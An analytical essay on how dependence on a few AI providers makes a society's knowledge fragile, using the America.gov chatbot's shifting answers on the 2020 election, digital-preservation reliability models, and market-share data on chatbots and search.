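# How fragile a society's knowledge becomes when access to it runs through a few AI providers

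## What the worry is, and the terms it needs

Epistemic fragility is the degree to which the failure of a few institutions would leave people in a society unable to find or check things that somebody has already established. Librarians and archivists have worked on this problem for decades. It has changed because many people now look things up by asking a language model, a program that writes its replies in ordinary prose, and because few companies build the leading models. The worry is what people would lose if those companies went out of business, changed the answers or were ordered to withhold them.

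An episode from 2026 shows how many parties such an answer passes through. On 29 September the White House launched America.gov, a website where an AI model answers anyone's questions about the federal government. Reporters promptly asked it who won the 2020 presidential election, a question with a settled answer. The first replies named Joe Biden, with 306 electoral votes. The replies began to change while President Trump, who maintains that the election was stolen from him, was still speaking at the launch, according to the Associated Press report *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Kinnard, Rugaber and Weissert, 2026). The same question now brought up a notice that the site could not answer "political questions". In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) describes getting a refusal at about 9:15 the next morning, while a colleague in Arkansas got Biden's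 306 votes to Trump's 232. By the time Lotz's article came out that day, the original answer was back.

### Where an answer comes from

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) explains how these models work. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a function that determines what goes on to the next layer. Training repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in its output, works backwards to find which way to change each weight to reduce that error, and changes it slightly. For a language model, the examples come from a training corpus, a vast collection of texts and other data, and the correct output is roughly the next piece of text.

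A model's weights are what remains when training ends, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The weights also hold a great deal of information about the world, which Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) call "parametric knowledge" in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. People get this information by asking the model questions. They can't open the file of weights and look up the 2020 election, because no single line contains that information.

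America.gov runs on two models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, according to the government's chief design officer, cited in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026). Their developers can retrain the weights or stop offering the models. A company that keeps a model's weights private can end everyone's use of it by switching off its own machines. It can't do this if it has released open weights, which anyone may download and run, whether or not the training data are also public.

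Retrieval means looking up documents when a question is asked and answering from them instead of from the weights alone. America.gov's operators say it draws every answer from about 29,000 official websites and links to the originals. Federal agencies therefore also influence the answers, because rewriting or deleting a page changes the material the model works from. Retrieval does not guarantee that the reply follows the documents, though. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from public broadcasters in 18 countries tested four assistants in May and June 2025. Some answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot's answer also gave the date he died. The test used the free versions available in mid-2025, and the models have improved a good deal since, but the example shows why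 a link under an answer does not prove that the answer came from the linked page.

The software also places instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's question to tell the model how to behave and what to decline. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a hierarchy in which the model developer's instructions take precedence over those of whoever deploys the model in a product, and the deployer's take precedence over the user's. For America.gov, the deployer is the General Services Administration (GSA), which operates the site; a White House team called the National Design Studio built it. Instructions are by far the easiest part to change. Retraining a model takes time and a lot of computing, whereas a new sentence in a prompt can take effect the same day. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) notes that companies often use such edits as quick fixes and that most keep their prompts confidential.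 *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) adds that some have begun to publish theirs, sometimes after public pressure.

Changing a model's instructions also leaves its weights unchanged. A model whose instructions forbid it to name the winner of an election still has the name in its weights, and would give it under a different instruction. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) makes a broader claim, that the techniques developers use to align models with human values adjust what a model says "without altering what it knows". This holds for system prompts but is too broad, since some of those techniques retrain the weights.

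An answer may also depend on stored replies, the wording of the question, the chatbot's memory and chance. America.gov keeps some replies for up to two hours and serves them again. Lotz's colleagues sometimes got a different response when they framed the question another way. Some chatbots also remember earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), describes an audit in which 160 American users asked ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The audit tested memory because audits had usually left it out. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that a question on the edge of "too political" might fall on either side at random, or that Gemini and Grok might treat it differently. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs a foundation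 that evaluates AI, also allowed for chance but thought the site's rules might be skewing answers towards what the president's party wants.

Nobody outside knows which it was. The headline of Weissert's article blames the White House, but the reporting establishes only that the answers changed. A visitor to the site is even less able to tell, because everything arrives in one paragraph of prose. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) observes that conversational assistants can collapse retrieval, ranking, synthesis and framing into a single response. A search engine at least showed the reader a list of competing pages. *Position* (2026), an essay on AI as an extension of the mind, calls the move from that list to one finished answer "epistemic centralization".

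A provider is a company or public body that runs an AI model to answer other people's questions. The GSA is a provider through America.gov. Google supplies the GSA, but it counts as a provider because of its own chatbot.

### What epistemic fragility is

Epistemic fragility is how much of its ability to find and check what is known a society would lose if a few institutions failed, and how slowly it would recover that ability. It is always relative to a particular set of institutions, and a society can be fragile even if none of them has failed.

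To make the definition a little more precise, suppose that a small group of institutions fails at time zero. Of all the questions people could answer and check before then, let *ℓ*(*t*) be the share they can no longer answer and check at time *t*. Fragility depends on how high *ℓ* rises and how long it stays up, which the area under the curve, ∫ *ℓ*(*t*) d*t*, roughly combines. By this measure, losing half of the questions for two days is equivalent to losing all of them for one day. Losing two per cent for fifty years is equivalent to losing all of them for a year, although hardly anyone would notice when it began. The measure is crude because it gives the dose of a medicine the same weight as the score of a football match, and nobody has the data to compute it for a real society. A false answer also counts as a loss, because someone who receives one and has no way of finding out can no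 longer answer the question, whatever they believe.

Fragile knowledge is different from ignorance. Marchal and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Hardwig's point that no one can master every subject, so we all depend on the testimony of others. Forgetting who won the 2020 election doesn't matter here if a person could find out in a minute. But a well-informed population's knowledge might be very fragile if all its information came from one place and nobody could check it anywhere else.

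Loss of skill is closer to fragility and easier to confuse with it. Hila argues that people who can get reliably correct answers from a model have less reason to understand why the answers are correct, and that a society that hands over its understanding on a large scale will end up with less of it. Marchal and colleagues have the same fear about curiosity and judgment. If they are right, the damage happens even while the providers work perfectly, and it would happen with a thousand independent providers too. Fragility concerns what follows when providers stop working or go wrong. Loss of skill also slows repair, because a society short of people who can read the original sources will take longer to notice an error and correct it.

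Fragility also differs from a narrowing of views. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) discusses "knowledge collapse", a gradual shrinking of the range of perspectives in circulation as people get more of their knowledge from models that give similar answers. This can happen without any failure, and it affects fragility only to the extent that people can no longer find the views that have stopped circulating.

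The last term is market power, which economists define as a firm's ability to keep its prices higher, or its quality lower, than competition would allow. Fragility differs from market power in the business of answering questions, as two imaginary cases show.

In the first, a single publisher sells the only encyclopedia in a country, at whatever price it likes, and every town has a printed set. The publisher has almost total market power. If it goes bankrupt, people can still look up everything the next day that they could look up before, so *ℓ* is close to zero. It rises slowly, and only because the volumes age and new discoveries are not added. If the publisher instead stays in business and rewrites an awkward chapter in a new edition, anyone can compare the new volume with the old one. Fragility is therefore low, with one exception: if the text was wrong in the first printing, every town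 has the same mistake, and comparing copies will never reveal it. If the publisher then moves the encyclopedia online and the towns pulp their sets, fragility rises sharply, even though the firm, its market share and the text have not changed.

In the second case, a hundred chatbot brands compete on price, and all of them send their questions to one company's model. Users can switch between brands in seconds, and no brand has much market power. But if the company withdraws the model, all hundred chatbots stop working, and if it retrains the model badly, they are all wrong about the same things. Counting brands would therefore make this society look safer than it is. The measure that matters is independence, the degree to which one provider's failure leaves the others' chances of failing unchanged.

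Systems can be independent for one kind of failure but not for another. Each of the hundred firms writes its own instructions, so if one forbids its chatbot to discuss elections, the other ninety-nine are unaffected. America.gov has the opposite arrangement, in which one operator, the GSA, uses two separately trained models. An error peculiar to Gemini need not appear in Grok, but an order to the GSA would affect both.

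Losing a hundred chatbots would do little harm in a country where people can still use a good library. The definition counts the total loss to a society after it has fallen back on its other sources of knowledge, so the argument for fragility needs a premise about those sources as well as premises about the providers.

### The argument

1. Access to knowledge increasingly runs through a few providers.
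2. The sources that could stand in for them are weakening, and some knowledge exists only with the providers.
3. Providers can fail, alter answers or withhold them.
4. Their failures tend to coincide and to go unnoticed.

Therefore, part of what a society knows could be lost or falsified faster than it is repaired.

The conclusion is only that knowledge could be damaged faster than it can be repaired, so someone might accept it and still think the danger remote. But none of the premises is about repair, and the comparison of speeds has to rest on premises 2 and 4 together. People have to notice a fault before they can repair it, and they need a sound source to repair it from. If repair turned out to be quick anyway, the conclusion might be false even though all the premises were true.

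Figures on what people do would refute premise 1 if they showed that people who use chatbots still get most of what they know elsewhere, that their questions go to many providers with separately trained models, or that the shift has stopped. Individual signs of a shift are easy to find. For example, *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump signed an order at the launch requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the new site. But the order concerns services, so it is weak evidence about where a nation gets its facts.

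Premise 2 makes two claims, and a critic has to answer both. The first is that newspapers, reference works and libraries are weakening, which would be refuted if they proved to be as well funded, complete and heavily used as ever. The second is that some information is held only by a provider, such as data it alone has bought or collected, and would become unavailable if the provider did. To refute this, a critic would have to show that an ordinary person could use public sources to answer any question the models can, without spending an unreasonable amount of time or money.

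As worded, premise 3 is almost impossible to refute, because it is only about what providers *can* do. It covers four kinds of event. In an institutional failure, the organisation closes, changes hands, runs out of money or takes up another mission. In a loss of access, the content or the model still exists, or did until recently, but people cannot use it. In distortion, an answer departs from the evidence, by accident or by design. In censorship, someone with power over a provider makes it withhold knowledge that it could have given. The refusals on America.gov were censorship if somebody ordered them, and closer to chance if Nesting's guess is right, but users would see the same thing either way. The version of premise 3 worth testing is that such events are frequent and large enough to matter. A long record in which they were rare, short and confined to trivial questions would refute it.

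Premise 4 is that providers' failures coincide. If two providers are each out of action 1 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both will be out together 0.01 per cent of the time, or under an hour a year. Records of outages and errors would refute the premise if joint failures were about as rare as they would be if failures were independent. A joint rate near 1 per cent would mean that the two providers almost always fail together. The three assistants that named the wrong pope in the same week suggest that errors coincide, but the EBU chose them as examples from about 2,700 answers, so they don't show how often this happens.

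Testing the claim that failures go unnoticed requires a different measurement, the time between a change in the answers and a public report of it. If that time were usually hours or days, for obscure questions as well as famous ones, that half of premise 4 would be false. The America.gov case supports the critic, since reporters caught the change the same afternoon. But they were asking a question whose answer they already knew, on launch day, and they got an open refusal.

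## What preservation research says about copies, independence and checking

Failures that coincide and failures that nobody notices are old problems in digital preservation, the branch of library and archive work that tries to keep digital files usable for decades or centuries. People in this field assume every disk, program and organisation they rely on will fail eventually. They have studied how the chance of losing a file depends on the number of copies, what those copies have in common and how often someone checks them.

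### Thirteen threats

*Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* (Rosenthal, Robertson and colleagues, 2005) defines the goal of a preservation system as keeping its information accessible to users over a long time. This goal is stricter than storage, because a system that keeps a tape in perfect condition still fails if nobody has a machine that can play it.

Rosenthal and colleagues list thirteen threats to digital preservation. Storage media decay, hardware breaks down, software has bugs, networks corrupt data in transit, and outside services, such as the one that turns a web address into a location, stop working. Media and hardware also become obsolete. When software becomes obsolete, the bits survive but no program can turn them into a readable document. The other threats are operator mistakes, natural disasters, attacks by outsiders, attacks by insiders, economic failure and organisational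 failure. A book can sit on a dry shelf for ten years at almost no cost, but digital storage constantly needs electricity, staff and new machines. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore consider it much more vulnerable than paper to an interruption in funding.

Specialists would now rank these threats differently. Reich and Rosenthal (2025), in *Lots Of Cliff Keeps Stuff Safe*, call format obsolescence a "theoretical threat" and say the practical problem is to collect the bits and make sure they survive. LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") is a preservation system developed at Stanford University, partly by the people who wrote the 2005 paper. Its *Preservation Principles* rank human action, deliberate or accidental, above every other danger. Wheatley (2022), in the practitioner guidance *A Risk Driven Approach to Bitstream Preservation*, updated in 2025, reports that practitioners often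 blame human error most, and adds ransomware as a growing threat. Much of the evidence for these rankings is anecdotal, because institutions that lose data tend to cover it up.

Rosenthal and colleagues argue that to withstand such threats, a system must have no single point of failure, meaning no component whose breakdown alone can lose the content. Its components must be diverse, so that one bug or one supplier's collapse can't affect all of them and staff can replace parts a few at a time. It also needs regular audits to find damage before users do. Most items in an archive go unopened for years, so without audits errors would pile up.

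Closed software undermines all this, because if only one company's program can read a library's files, the content is "hostage to the vendor's survival", however many copies the library has. With open-source software, anyone can keep the program alongside the files, and a bankruptcy court cannot sell it off.

### Two copies

A library that keeps two copies of a file on separate disks loses the file only if the second copy fails before anyone has repaired the first. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, by Baker, Shah and colleagues, turns this observation into a model.

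The model has two kinds of fault. A visible fault, such as a whole disk failing, is one the library notices at once. A latent fault is damage nobody has noticed yet, such as a few decayed bits in a file no one has opened. The window of vulnerability runs from the first fault to the end of its repair. It lasts only as long as the repair if the fault is visible, but a latent fault adds the time before somebody finds the damage.

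| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| MV | mean time until a copy suffers a visible fault |
| ML | mean time until a copy suffers a latent fault |
| MRV | mean time to repair a visible fault |
| MDL | mean time from a latent fault to its discovery |
| MRL | mean time to repair a latent fault after its discovery |
| α | correlation factor: 1 if faults are independent, lower if one fault brings on another |
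| MTTDL | mean time to data loss, when no good copy remains |

Baker and colleagues assume that faults occur at random, at an average rate that doesn't change as the disk ages. The chance of a fault within a time *t* is then 1 − e^(−*t*/M), where M is the mean time to a fault. When *t* is much shorter than M, this is close to *t*/M. A disk that fails once in a hundred years on average therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of failing in any one year.

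So after a visible fault in the first copy, the chance that the second copy also fails within the window is MRV/MV for another visible fault plus MRV/ML for a latent one. After a latent fault in the first copy, the window is MDL + MRL, and the two chances are (MDL + MRL)/MV and (MDL + MRL)/ML. Visible faults arrive at a rate of 1/MV and latent faults at a rate of 1/ML. Multiplying each rate by the chance that a second fault follows in time, and adding the results, gives the rate of loss:

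1/MTTDL = (1/MV) · (MRV/MV + MRV/ML) + (1/ML) · ((MDL + MRL)/MV + (MDL + MRL)/ML)

This still assumes that the copies fail independently. If they share a power supply or an administrator, the first fault makes a second more likely. The model represents this by shortening the mean time to the second fault from MV to α·MV, and from ML to α·ML. With α = 0.1, the second fault comes ten times sooner on average. Every chance in the formula is then divided by α, so the mean time to loss is multiplied by α. When latent faults are much more common than visible ones, the whole expression shrinks to

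MTTDL ≈ α · ML² / (MRL + MDL)

Halving the time it takes to find damage nearly doubles the mean time to loss, provided that repair is quick by comparison.

Baker and colleagues calculate this for two copies on what was then an expensive disk. Such a disk has a visible fault every 1.4 million hours on average, and they assume that latent faults are five times as frequent, one every 280,000 hours. Repair takes twenty minutes. If nobody ever looks for latent faults, the first one goes unrepaired and a second fault is almost certain to follow. The mean time to loss is then roughly the mean time to a single latent fault, 280,000 hours or 32 years, so the second copy adds hardly any protection. With three checks a year, a latent fault goes undetected for an average of half the interval between checks, or 1,460 hours.

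| Checks | α | Mean time to loss | Chance of loss within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 32 years | 79% |
| Three a year | 1 | 6,129 years | 0.8% |
| Three a year | 0.1 | 613 years | 7.8% |

The last two rows use the shortened formula. The full formula gives about 5,100 and 510 years, because visible faults are slightly too common here to ignore, but the conclusion is the same.

Buying better disks is a poor substitute for checking the copies. One expensive disk cost about fourteen times as much per byte as an ordinary one. By the manufacturer's figures, it had a 3 per cent chance of failing outright in five years, compared with 7 per cent for the ordinary disk, and would suffer about six unrecoverable bit errors, compared with about eight. For an archive that doesn't need speed, the money would be better spent on extra copies.

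The table is not a forecast, though. Greenan, Plank and Wylie, in *Mean time to meaningless*, accept mean time to data loss for quick comparisons between systems but call its absolute values "essentially meaningless". Standard models of this kind in effect treat every disk as new after each repair, but real disks wear out and their faults come in clusters. The measure also leaves out how much data is lost. Rosenthal (2010) points out in *Bit Preservation* that a system that loses a kilobyte every thousand years may be far better than one that loses everything every million years. The comparison between the rows still holds despite these objections. Checking increased the mean time to data loss more than a hundredfold, and dependence between the copies then reduced it by a factor of ten.

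### More than two

For larger numbers of copies, Baker and colleagues simplify. They assume that the library finds latent faults at once, so that MDL is close to zero, and that both kinds of fault are equally frequent and take equally long to repair. With *r* replicas, the first fault opens a window of length MRV, and the library loses the file if the other *r* − 1 copies all fail inside it. Each does so with a chance of about MRV/(α·MV). Multiplying these *r* − 1 chances together, and then by the rate of first faults, 1/MV, gives the rate of loss. Turned upside down, it becomes

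MTTDL = MV · (α·MV/MRV)^(*r*−1)

Suppose each copy fails once in ten years and takes a tenth of a year, about five weeks, to replace. If the copies are independent, each additional one multiplies the mean time to loss by a hundred, so two copies last 1,000 years on average and three last 100,000. With α = 0.1, each additional copy multiplies it by only ten, and the library needs five copies to reach 100,000 years. With α = 0.01, the multiplier is one and further copies add nothing, because the other copies fail, on average, within the five weeks it takes to replace the first. The formula is only rough at that extreme.

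Nobody knows the true value of α. The figure of 0.1 comes from an earlier paper on disk arrays, and Baker and colleagues think the true value could lie anywhere in a range spanning at least five orders of magnitude. They also acknowledge that a single factor vastly simplifies how faults affect one another.

It is well established that failures of separate copies can be linked. Baker and colleagues cite a six-month log of every fault among 368 disks at Berkeley, in which a single power cut accounted for 22 per cent of all machine restarts. They also describe a data centre destroyed in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its work passed automatically to a second site across the river, as planned. But both sites depended on the same staff, who couldn't get to the second site through the chaos in the streets, and eventually it stopped too.

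Some shared dependencies are less obvious than a river. If a library encrypts all its copies with the same key and loses the key, it loses every copy. Wheatley warns about storage gateways, products that give a library a single point of access to several apparently separate stores, because a bug or an intruder could affect all of them through the gateway. Wheatley also mentions institutions that put different staff in charge of contracts with different cloud companies, so that one billing mistake cannot close all the accounts. The British Library similarly ensured that no administrator could affect more than one replica.

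### Hosts that fail, and shocks that fell several

A decayed bit and a bankruptcy are very different events, although the formula for *r* replicas treats them alike. Altman and Landau (2024), in *Selecting Efficient and Reliable Preservation Strategies*, ran hundreds of thousands of simulations in which a library keeps copies of a collection with several outside hosts, and faults occur at four levels:

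- **Disk sectors.** A small stretch of disk goes bad and spoils one copy of one document.
- **Local conditions.** A broken air conditioner or a noisy power supply makes sectors go bad faster for a while.
- **Hosts.** A storage company closes, merges or shuts the account by mistake, and one copy of the whole collection is gone.
- **Shocks.** A recession, war or act of censorship takes out several hosts together, or shortens the lives of all of them.

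No reasonable number of unchecked copies prevented significant losses from bad sectors over a long period, and three copies with a yearly audit did better than five without one. Five copies with a yearly audit lost little or nothing in a hundred years, across the whole range of disk quality that Altman and Landau thought plausible. Bad local conditions didn't change this, because they have the same effect as a somewhat worse disk.

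The result no longer holds once the hosts themselves can fail. Five copies and a yearly audit then protect a collection for thirty to a hundred years only if the hosts have half-lives of at least eight to ten years, meaning that at least half of them still exist after that time. Altman and Landau call such half-lives optimistic, since reviews of company lifetimes put the half-life of firms at ten years at most.

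A library can compensate by checking more often. In an earlier version of the paper, Altman and Landau (2019) compared a single yearly audit with the same audit split into four quarterly parts. With quarterly audits, the library checks no more documents but contacts every host four times a year instead of once, and the collection survived far more often. The library needs to request only a few files to find out whether a host still has the collection, because each simulated host has either all of it or none.

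Shocks are harder to withstand. When a shock could remove two hosts at once, neither five nor seven copies with quarterly checks gave enough protection, and the library had to check weekly and perhaps add a few copies. When a shock could remove three, the library might lose everything even with nine copies and monthly checks, while eight copies and weekly checks were probably enough. Frequent checks matter so much because they shorten the window of vulnerability. A library with eight copies that loses three still has five, and it is safe as long as it notices the loss and finds new hosts before the next shock.

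How a library chooses which documents to check also matters. Some institutions check a random sample every month, say a tenth of the collection. If the monthly samples are independent, about 28 per cent of the documents will still be unchecked after a year (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). Altman and Landau instead recommend working through the whole collection in weekly portions, so that each document is checked once a year. They combine this with five to seven copies for most circumstances and seven or eight for very severe upheavals.

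Altman and Landau assumed the frequency and reach of the shocks in these simulations rather than measuring them, but they tested a wide range of values. They conclude that the most critical risk comes from vulnerabilities that hosts share. They advise libraries to ask which country's laws apply to each host and which other companies it relies on for storage. Two hosts that rent space from the same company give less protection than two independent hosts.

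### Who does the checking

An audit needs something to compare a file with. Archives commonly use a digest, a short string computed from the file that changes with almost any change to the file. The archive stores the digest when the file arrives, computes it again later and compares the two. If they differ, the file or the stored digest has been damaged. If they match, the file is probably intact, unless an intruder has replaced both. The digests therefore need preserving as carefully as the files, preferably in a different system, which then needs auditing too. Rosenthal and colleagues describe this as an infinite regress.

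LOCKSS avoids this problem by having libraries audit one another. Each library computes a digest of its own copy and exchanges that digest with the others. If its copy differs from the consensus, it fetches a good one from the publisher or another member. To change the record, an attacker would have to alter the great majority of the copies within a short time. The system is deliberately slow because fast automatic repair could also spread a corrupted copy quickly. According to LOCKSS, members repair automatically only when the consensus is overwhelming, so people have time to investigate less clear cases.

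Three copies is a common standard, but that can be too few to settle a disagreement by vote. According to LOCKSS, if one copy is unavailable, even briefly, and the other two disagree, nobody can tell which is right.

The library needs even more checkers if some of them may give false replies. Suppose an attacker controls *s* out of *n* checkers. The library can't wait for all *n* replies, because the attacker's checkers may never answer, so it has to decide after *n* − *s* replies. But the *s* missing replies may all belong to honest checkers that are slow, which leaves *n* − 2*s* honest replies and *s* false ones. The honest replies outnumber the false ones only if *n* − 2*s* is greater than *s*, so the library needs at least 3*s* + 1 checkers. Computer scientists call the ability to work correctly despite such false or missing replies Byzantine fault tolerance.

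Altman and Landau apply the rule to systems like LOCKSS, in which every host stores a copy and checks the others' copies. Seven hosts are enough if an attacker controls two. If a shock might also destroy three hosts at random, the library needs ten, because only four of the seven would survive and the attacker could control two of them. If the attacker controls only one host and the shock is the same, Altman and Landau consider eight sufficient, which is one more than the rule requires.

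Many libraries now leave the checking to the company that stores the files. Wheatley cites a 2021 survey in which only about half of the institutions using cloud storage received any information from their provider about the integrity of their files. About a third of those that received it couldn't use it. Large cloud companies may well be excellent at keeping files intact, and Wheatley sees little need to repeat all their checks, but a library that relies on a provider's own report is letting the provider audit itself.

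### Why there is no right number of copies

In 2005 the digital archives of Florida and the British Library kept three or four copies of each item, while LOCKSS kept anywhere from six to more than eighty. Wheatley calls "3" the typical but crude answer to how many copies to keep. Three copies in one building give little protection against fire.

Rosenthal's deeper objection is that no feasible experiment could confirm that a system is reliable enough. For a petabyte (a million gigabytes) to have an even chance of surviving a century undamaged, each bit would need a half-life of about 60 million times the age of the universe. Testing this within a year would require monitoring a thousand petabytes for a handful of changed bits, with practically no mistakes in the comparison. Migrating the data to new machines every few years doesn't make the requirement easier to meet, because the bits are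 at risk for just as long and the migration can introduce errors.

Models don't solve the problem either, because they depend on failure rates that are hard to measure. Rosenthal's blog post *How few copies?* (2016), a reply to early results from Landau's simulation, calls correlated failures "the elephant in the room". Storage fails so rarely that only the largest operators see enough failures to measure a rate, and measuring how failures correlate would take vastly more data. The models also tend to leave out the threats that do the most damage. Operator error reportedly caused three-quarters of data loss incidents over twenty years at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, but the model that Rosenthal examines as the state of the art leaves it out. Rosenthal concludes that estimates from such models give the minimum rate of loss to expect.

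Altman and Landau have since answered part of this objection by including hosts and shocks and by testing wide ranges of values, so that their advice doesn't depend on one guess. They still can't say where in those ranges a real library falls. The objection therefore rules out a universal number and suggests that the published numbers are more likely too low than too high. It doesn't change the general advice, since Rosenthal agrees that data are safer with more copies, more independent copies and more frequent audits.

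### Files and answers

Rosenthal defines a system for keeping bits as successful if the string of bits that comes out later, S(*i*), always equals the string that went in, S(0). A model's weights are a string of bits, and so are its training corpus and the court records, newspapers and government pages that a chatbot retrieves. Everything above applies directly to these, and two libraries that hold the same weights can confirm that their copies match by exchanging digests.

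An AI's answer has no original version, S(0), against which to check later answers. Two correct replies to the same question may not share a sentence, and the correct reply can change, as the answer to "Who is the pope?" did in 2025. An auditor who compared today's answer with a digest of last month's would treat a harmless rewording as damage and approve an unchanged answer that had gone out of date. LOCKSS had a milder version of this problem in 2005, when its audits worked only for material that publishers did not change after publication. Rosenthal and colleagues thought that preserving a constantly updated site such as BBC News with complete fidelity would remain out of reach.

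Comparing models with one another is also less informative than comparing replicas. Replicas start out identical, so if they differ, at least one of them has changed. Models were never identical, so they may disagree because they learned from different texts, or agree because they learned the same mistake or are both out of date. To find out whether an answer is true, somebody has to check it against evidence that somebody else has kept, such as a certified election result. That evidence is also stored in files, which need copies, independence and audits of their own.

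The closest precedent for checking an answer is a method that Altman and Landau propose for file formats. A library runs several independently written programs on a small set of test documents and counts a program as failed if it can no longer read them. This tests what the software does, whether or not its bits have changed. Somebody could test a chatbot in much the same way, with questions whose answers they have looked up in preserved sources. A small sample is enough to check a simulated host, which has either everything or nothing, but a provider can answer 999 questions properly and alter the answer to the thousandth. A few test questions will show that a provider has gone offline, but somebody can find an altered topic only by asking about it.

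Archives need audits because hardly anyone opens the files. Chatbots are in use all day, and their users often catch errors about famous facts. They are less likely to catch other errors, since most people ask a question because they don't know the answer, and a false reply can be as fluent as a true one. Such an error can remain a latent fault even after thousands of people have read it.

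## How concentrated access to knowledge through AI is

The first premise of the argument is that access to knowledge increasingly runs through a few providers. Counting companies is a poor way to test this, because a market with one giant and nine tiny rivals has ten companies, but the giant's failure would affect almost everyone.

### The effective number of providers

A better count gives large providers more weight. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the providers' shares of all the questions people ask, the effective number of providers is

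*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

When *n* providers have equal shares, each squared share is 1/*n*², so the squares add up to 1/*n* and *N* equals *n*. Unequal shares lower *N*. Shares of 60, 20, 15 and 5 per cent have squares of 0.36, 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.425, so *N* is about 2.4. This market of four companies is as concentrated as one with two or three equal companies. The sum of the squares is also the chance that two questions picked at random went to the same company.

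Competition authorities call this sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They write the shares as percentages, which makes the result 10,000 times larger, so an index of 2,500 means four effective providers.

How concentrated access is depends on which use of AI is measured. People get information from chatbots they open themselves, products that businesses build on a supplier's model, and the summaries that search engines put above their results. Providers' shares differ so much between these uses that a single figure for "AI" would be misleading.

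### Chatbots

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people conducted that February, found that about half of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. About four in ten adults use them to search for information, one of the two most common uses. Worldwide, ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users by November, according to Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products. He also said that ChatGPT receives about a fifth as many search-type queries as Google. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported both figures in *OpenAI消费者产品负责人称，ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿、过去60天新增约2亿* (2026).

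People use chatbots for some kinds of question much more than others. Only 13 per cent of the Americans in the Pew survey used them for news. Across 48 countries and territories, 10 per cent of people do so weekly, up from 7 per cent in 2025, but only 1 per cent call AI their main source of news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Press Gazette notes that weekly use isn't rising in Britain or the United States. Those who do use chatbots for news mostly ask follow-up questions (42 per cent) or for the latest news (35 per cent). A third ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable, so they depend on the same provider both for information and for checking it.

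ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites fell from 76.4 to 52.7 per cent in the year to May 2026, according to data from the analytics firm Similarweb reported in PPC Land (2026). Google's Gemini rose from 8.9 to 27.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude from 1.6 to 8.9. These changes raised the effective number of providers from 1.7 to 2.8. By August ChatGPT's share had risen again to 55.5 per cent, according to *Similarweb*, and the effective number had fallen to about 2.6.

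Phone apps are a little less concentrated. The American Bazaar cited figures from another analytics firm, Sensor Tower, showing that at the end of May ChatGPT had 46.4 per cent of users, Gemini 27.7 and Claude 10.3, while every other assistant had less than 5. But the same three accounted for 89 per cent of the time people spent in assistant apps, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026).

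These levels are less certain than the trend. Fortune (2026) cites a third firm, Apptopia, which gave Elon Musk's Grok 15.2 per cent of the app market at the start of 2026, over three times Sensor Tower's figure for May. All three firms agree that ChatGPT lost a lot of market share in the preceding year.

### Businesses and search engines

A bank's help desk or a hospital's booking assistant may answer the public under its own name while sending each question to an AI company's model. ThinkTech's *Vendor Concentration* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google receive 90 per cent of what customers pay for this kind of access to leading models. It puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration at 2,900 to 3,100, equivalent to a market split equally among 3.2 to 3.4 providers. ThinkTech gives no source for the estimate, but the two figures are compatible, since shares of 40,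 30 and 20 per cent would produce an index of 2,900 before counting other providers. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of how many questions each company handles, because a company that charges twice as much per answer looks twice as large.

Search is far more concentrated. Google's share fell below 90 per cent for the first time since 2015, according to Communications of the ACM, but the effective number of providers is still only about 1.2. Google now also answers many searches itself, with summaries called AI Overviews. These appear on more than 43 per cent of American searches, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), and six in ten adults in the Pew survey said they read such summaries. The Reuters Institute notes that Google turns AI Overviews off for some news queries, especially those about breaking news.

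| Where people ask | Date | Largest provider's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot websites | June 2025 | 76.4% | 1.7 |
| Chatbot websites | May 2026 | 52.7% | 2.8 |
| Chatbot websites | August 2026 | 55.5% | 2.6 |
| Chatbot apps | May 2026 | 46.4% | 3.2–3.3 |
| Paid access for businesses | mid-2026 | not published | 3.2–3.4 |
| Search engines | 2025 | just under 90% | 1.2 |

Google may therefore be a larger source of AI answers than OpenAI. By Fry's figure, ChatGPT gets about twenty search-type questions for every hundred Google searches. If 43 of those hundred searches show a summary, Google's summaries outnumber ChatGPT's answers to such questions by about two to one. The comparison is rough, because the 43 per cent figure covers only the United States, Fry's ratio is not limited to one country, and many people scroll past the summary. It still changes how to read the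 table, because Gemini's gain on chatbot websites equals more than three-quarters of ChatGPT's loss. Much of the apparent spread of power therefore went to Google, which already dominated search.

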